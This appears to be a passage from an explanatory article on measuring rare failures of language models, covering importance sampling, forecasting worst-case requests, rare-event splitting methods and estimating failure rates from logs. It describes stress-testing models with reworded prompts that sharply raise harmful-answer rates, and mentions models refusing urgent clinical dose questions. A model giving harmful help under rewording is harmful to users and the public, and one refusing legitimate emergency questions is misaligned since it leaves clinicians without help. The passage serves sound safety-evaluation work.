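A benchmark that samples one answer per request would rate the last four models as almost equally safe. Some of the increase could come from errors by the LLM judge. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, that alone would put about 63% of requests in the last column. The much lower figure for Olmo suggests the judge is more accurate than this, at least on Olmo's answers.

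Generating 10,000 answers per request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered each model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, sampled answers from the altered version, and corrected for the alteration:

estimated probability = average of h(x) × p(x) / q(x)

For each answer x, h(x) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The original model gives that answer with probability p(x), and the altered model with probability q(x). Each answer sampled from the altered model counts as h(x)p(x)/q(x) failures, so a harmful answer that the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to give counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to a model's weights,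 so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

Angell and colleagues then had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the models being tested. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of the 25 rewordings. This example is extreme, but the probabilities for other requests also shifted by several powers of ten. Even a precise estimate for one synthetic prompt may therefore be a poor guide to how a model responds when users ask the same thing in their own words.

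In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) addressed a different problem, that developers test far fewer requests than users will send. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, estimated how likely each test request was to produce an unwanted behavior, then examined how the highest of these probabilities grew as they added requests. If only one request in n has a probability above Q(n), then −ln Q(n) tends to shrink by the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

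For example, suppose one request in 100 has a probability above 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1%. −ln Q then falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold drop in frequency, one request in 10,000 will have a probability above about 4.6%, and one in 100,000 above about 13%. This lets the developer forecast high-risk requests without having tested one.

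Jones and colleagues fitted this trend to the ten highest probabilities in each test set. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. This margin is wide, but the usual alternative is a test that shows no failures and gives no estimate of the risk across more requests. Most of the misuse forecasts were for the probability of one particular harmful sentence, not of harmful help in general. The same model, given the same instructions, generated both the test requests and the larger set. The results therefore show that forecasts can extend to a larger number of similar requests, but not that forecasts from synthetic requests hold for naturalistic ones.

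Angell and colleagues also forecast the worst case among unseen requests. They divided the reworded requests at random, so almost every "unseen" request closely resembled others in the set they used to make the forecast. Real users' requests would be a harder test.

Importance sampling can fail when nobody can find an example of the rare event, because the estimate is likely to be zero even if the true probability isn't (Wu and Hilton, 2024, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*). Another approach is to break a rare event into more common steps. An event with a probability of one in a million could consist of six steps that each have a probability of one in ten, with each step starting from the samples that passed the previous one. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied this idea to the internal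 activity of very small models, for events as rare as one in a billion. Their method was often more accurate than the best earlier one, but the earlier one tended to overestimate, so it did better when the scoring heavily penalized underestimates. For a catastrophic failure, an overestimate may be the safer mistake. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, instead give more of the sampling budget to unfinished answers that seem likely to end in the failure.

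These methods are not yet routine. Xun and colleagues tested several ways of producing typical examples of a rare behavior, using a small model's answers to 20 WildChat prompts. The behaviors were simple, such as swearing or using a Chinese character, and occurred in between one in 100,000 and one in 10 answers. The researchers compared the results with a billion labelled answers and found no method that used little compute and also reproduced the behavior as it normally appeared. Instructing the model to show the behavior took little compute, but the examples differed a lot from natural ones. A developer who studied only such examples might fix the wrong version of a problem.

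### Requests that no log contains

Logs also lack requests that people have no reason to make yet. Few people would ask a chatbot to change the settings on a hospital's servers before it can do so. When a new model gains that ability, replaying old conversations will mostly test it on things the old model could already do. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that even stratified sampling would not be enough if a severe failure depends on a new ability that old conversations rarely call for. Test writers can instead start from the new ability and write requests for it.

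Another problem is that people determined to misuse a model adapt to it. A log contains what they asked an earlier model, but they will change their requests if a new model has different weaknesses. Jones and colleagues assume that test requests and later requests come from the same source, and acknowledge that this may not hold for adversaries. Prompts from an expert who spends days trying to make a model fail resemble a determined misuser's requests much more closely than a random sample of chats does, so a synthetic test could well have higher ecological validity here than a replay.

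Refusals can also be rare and severe. A hospital's log of 100,000 messages might contain only two in which a doctor asks about a dangerous dose during an emergency. Clinicians could write 300 such questions, including terse ones that a doctor might type under pressure. Any refusal would be worth fixing, even if the question comes up only twice a year.

### Getting from a possible failure to a rate

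One harmful answer to an invented request proves that a model can give such an answer, as Mook's defense of artificial experiments implies. If the harm is grave and the developer can prevent it, the developer may not need to know how often it would happen. But a developer that can't fix every failure needs failure rates to decide which to work on first and whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

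The number of failures testers find depends on how hard they looked and where, so it is not a rate of this kind. Jones and colleagues warn that a search for failures can turn up some that are too rare to ever occur in practice and miss others by looking in the wrong place. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, avoid part of this problem by generating prompts through a random process, which makes the failure rate well defined. They needed as few as 200 runs to estimate how often a model would write an excessively long answer, and tested models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the process assembles prompts from word fragments rather than real user text. Eshra and colleagues say their figures are useful for comparing models under controlled conditions but are not estimates of how often users would see the behavior.

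Testers can estimate that by searching a log for requests like the ones that caused failures. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in response to 40% of a set of invented requests, and 20 in a million logged conversations contain a similar request. The estimated failure rate is then 20 × 0.4 = 8 per million conversations. If the search finds no similar requests in a million conversations, the rule of three puts their share below 3 per million, and the failure rate below about 1.2 per million. That could be reassuring for a minor failure but not for a grave one, because a service with a billion conversations a day could still have up to about 1,200 failures daily.

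Both calculations assume that the model fails as often on users' wording as on the testers', and the rewording results show how wrong this could be. It would be better to use the invented requests only to decide what to search for, then replay each of the 20 real conversations many times and count the failures. The result would still apply only to people who keep using the model as before.
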